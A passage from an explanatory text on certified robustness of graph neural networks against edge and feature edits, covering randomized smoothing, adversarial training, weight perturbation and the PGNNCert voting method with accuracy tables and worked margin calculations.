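| None | 98.01% | 36% |
| One | 1.98% | 48% |
| Both | 0.01% | 16% |

If $p=0.99$, the worst case for the defender is that the right votes fill the whole first row and half of the second. They then make up at least 36% + 24% = 60% of the votes on the attacked graph, enough for a certificate. For $r$ edits, there are $r+1$ rows whatever the size of the graph, so the calculation is fast. Most of the time goes into classifying the copies. With a million copies, Bojchevski and colleagues certified all the Cora-ML test nodes in under 25 minutes.

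Random additions cause another problem because they can outnumber a node's real edges. On Cora-ML, $p_+=0.01$ gives each node about 28 random neighbours, compared with about six real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore set the probabilities of adding and deleting edges separately. In a test that allowed edits to both edges and features, they deleted edges with probability 0.4 and added them with probability 0.00002, or about one random neighbour for every 18 nodes.

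In a comparison of GCN, GAT and APPNP, edge additions were the hardest edits to certify. GAT had the most certified predictions against feature edits, while APPNP had the most against edge edits. The paper concluded that none of the networks was "really robust".

Certificates for deletions can still help against an attacker who adds edges. If the attacker has added up to $r$ edges to the graph a defender receives, deleting those edges would restore the clean graph. A certificate for $r$ deletions therefore proves that the same voting classifier would make the same prediction on the clean graph.

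### Certified accuracy after adversarial training

Gosch and colleagues used smoothing to test their adversarially trained networks, with 100,000 copies and 95% confidence. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, where "Adversarial" means training against PR-BCD, combined with self-training.

| Network and training | Citeseer, no edits | Citeseer, 3 additions | Citeseer, 5 deletions | Cora, no edits | Cora, 3 additions | Cora, 5 deletions |
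|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 38.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 30.9 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| GCN, adversarial | 42.5 | 11.8 | 16.2 | 44.6 | 9.0 | 15.5 |
| GAT, ordinary | 24.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| GAT, adversarial | 28.2 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 37.3 | 8.1 | 9.8 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 56.2 | 44.1 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 37.7 | 40.9 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial | 71.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 75.0 |

Adversarial training greatly raises GPRGNN's certified accuracy. The gains are small for GAT and inconsistent for the GCN, whose certified accuracy under three additions rises on Citeseer but falls on Cora. The results are averages over three splits, and the standard error for the ordinary GCN on Citeseer is at least seven points before any edits.

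The choice of noise explains much of this pattern. Gosch and colleagues used $p_-=0.6$ and $p_+=0.01$, the values that Bojchevski and colleagues used for features. On the 2,485-node version of Cora, this noise gives each node about 25 random neighbours and leaves it fewer than two real ones. The ordinary GCN's accuracy falls from 79.9% to 30.9% without any attack.

A network that ignored its edges would be unaffected by the noise, and its three figures for each graph would be identical. The GPRGNN trained against PR-BCD comes close to this, which fits the earlier finding that such training leads it to suppress information from neighbours. Its certificates are valid, but they largely reflect how little it uses the graph. The version trained against LR-BCD uses information from neighbours more, and its certified accuracy on Cora falls from 74.7% with no edits to 67.5% with three added edges.

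### Certified accuracy after weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues used smoothing to compare an ordinary GCN with one trained using WT-AWP. They set $p_-=0.6$ and $p_+=0.01$ for feature edits and used milder noise for edge edits ($p_-=0.4$ and $p_+=0.001$). On Cora and Citeseer, WT-AWP raised certified accuracy against feature edits at every size they tested, but made little difference against edge edits.

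A plausible reason is that the first layer's weights multiply the features, so a small change to those weights is more like a change to the features than a new neighbour. The result also agrees with the DICE experiments, in which WT-AWP raised accuracy but did not slow its decline as the number of edits grew.

### PGNNCert: one edit, one vote

PGNNCert gives a guarantee against poisoning, and it holds with certainty instead of high probability. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks with Arbitrary Perturbations*, build the vote from separately trained networks:

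1. Apply a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed but random-looking number, to the identifiers of each edge's two nodes. Use the result to assign the edge to one of $S$ groups.
2. Train one GNN per group. Each GNN gets all the nodes, features and training labels, but only its own group's edges.
3. Let each GNN classify the node using its own group's edges, and return the class with the most votes.

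An edge's group depends only on its two nodes, so adding or deleting one edge changes one group and leaves the others alone. The other GNNs keep the same weights, provided that training is repeatable, and so cast the same votes. At worst, the edit moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two. With $n_a$ votes for the winner and $n_b$ for the runner-up, the certified size is

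$$P=\left\lfloor\frac{n_a-n_b-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 GNNs cast 38 votes for one class, 7 for a second and 5 for the rest. The margin is 31, so $P=15$. Fifteen edits could at worst narrow the count to 23 against 22, and a sixteenth could reverse the result. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most $S/2$ edits, or 25 here.

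A second version treats each edge as two one-way links and groups the links by the node that sends information. One edge edit can then change two votes, so the same vote count certifies only seven edge edits. But a new node can change at most one vote, however many links it has, which makes this version useful against an attacker who runs fake accounts. Li and colleagues found that, with five links per injected node, it had higher certified accuracy than three earlier methods, including the smoothing method of Bojchevski and colleagues.

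### What the votes cost

The table gives clean accuracy in percent for a single network trained on the whole graph and for PGNNCert's edge version with 50 groups. The last column is each graph's average number of neighbours divided by 50. Amazon-C is a graph of 13,752 products.

| Graph | GCN, single | GCN, vote | GAT, single | GAT, vote | Neighbours per node in one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
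| Cora-ML | 73 | 68 | 74 | 69 | 0.11 |
| Citeseer | 66 | 67 | 70 | 67 | 0.06 |
| PubMed | 86 | 83 | 85 | 85 | 0.09 |
| Amazon-C | 81 | 81 | 83 | 78 | 1.43 |

Voting lowers accuracy by at most five points, and GCN and GAT behave similarly. On all four graphs, the largest certified size is 25 edits, the limit set by 50 votes. Using more groups raises this limit but leaves each GNN with fewer edges, and in Li and colleagues' charts, clean accuracy falls as the number of groups grows.

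Certified accuracy at each number of edits appears mostly in charts, but exact figures are available for one Cora-ML result. With 60 groups and the second version of the method, a GCN had 67.5% clean accuracy and 58.8% certified accuracy at $P=25$. Each edge edit can change two votes in this version, so the guarantee covers 12 edge edits or 25 injected nodes. When Metattack made 40 changes to edges and nodes, more than the proof covers, accuracy fell only to 66.1%.

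To reach $P=25$ with 60 groups, the winning class needs more than 50 of the 60 votes. Each group holds about 140 edges, so at least 90% of the nodes have no neighbours in it. The GNNs classify those nodes from features alone, and all were trained on the same features and labels, so their agreement is unsurprising.

A single network that uses only node features would have a certificate against any number of edge edits, without extra computation. Li and colleagues do not include one, so their results don't show how much PGNNCert gains from the citation graphs. Amazon-C is a better test because its nodes keep more than one neighbour per group on average. PGNNCert needs $S$ times as much training as a single network, although its GNNs can train in parallel.

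### Twenty-five edits and four hundred

A 5% attack on Cora-ML makes about 399 edits. PGNNCert's limit of 25 edits is 0.3% of the edges, and the smoothing results above cover three additions or five deletions. To cover 399 edits, PGNNCert would have to divide the edges into at least 798 groups of about ten each.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under a whole-graph attack differ partly because they make different assumptions about the attacker. A certificate covers one node and allows the attacker to spend the whole budget on it. Certified accuracy combines these per-node results as if the attacker could choose a new set of edits for each node. In a whole-graph attack, a single set of edits has to harm many nodes at once.

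Suppose a classifier gets all 100 nodes of a graph right, and each node has one edit that would change only its prediction. Certified accuracy at one edit is 0%, but an attacker with one edit can lower accuracy only to 99%. DICE at 5% on Cora-ML makes 399 edits, an average of 0.28 edit endpoints per node, so a GCN can keep most of its accuracy even if no node has a certificate for that many edits.

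Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. If it is 58.8% for 12 edge edits, then no attack with 12 edits in total can push test accuracy below 58.8%. For someone who wants to protect a particular account from a few false links, that node's certificate is more useful than any whole-graph average.

A larger certified size is not always better, because it can be a sign of the over-robustness described earlier. For a paper with three citations, a certificate for 25 edits proves that the predicted topic would stay the same even if all three were removed and 22 false ones were added, so the prediction may depend very little on the citations.
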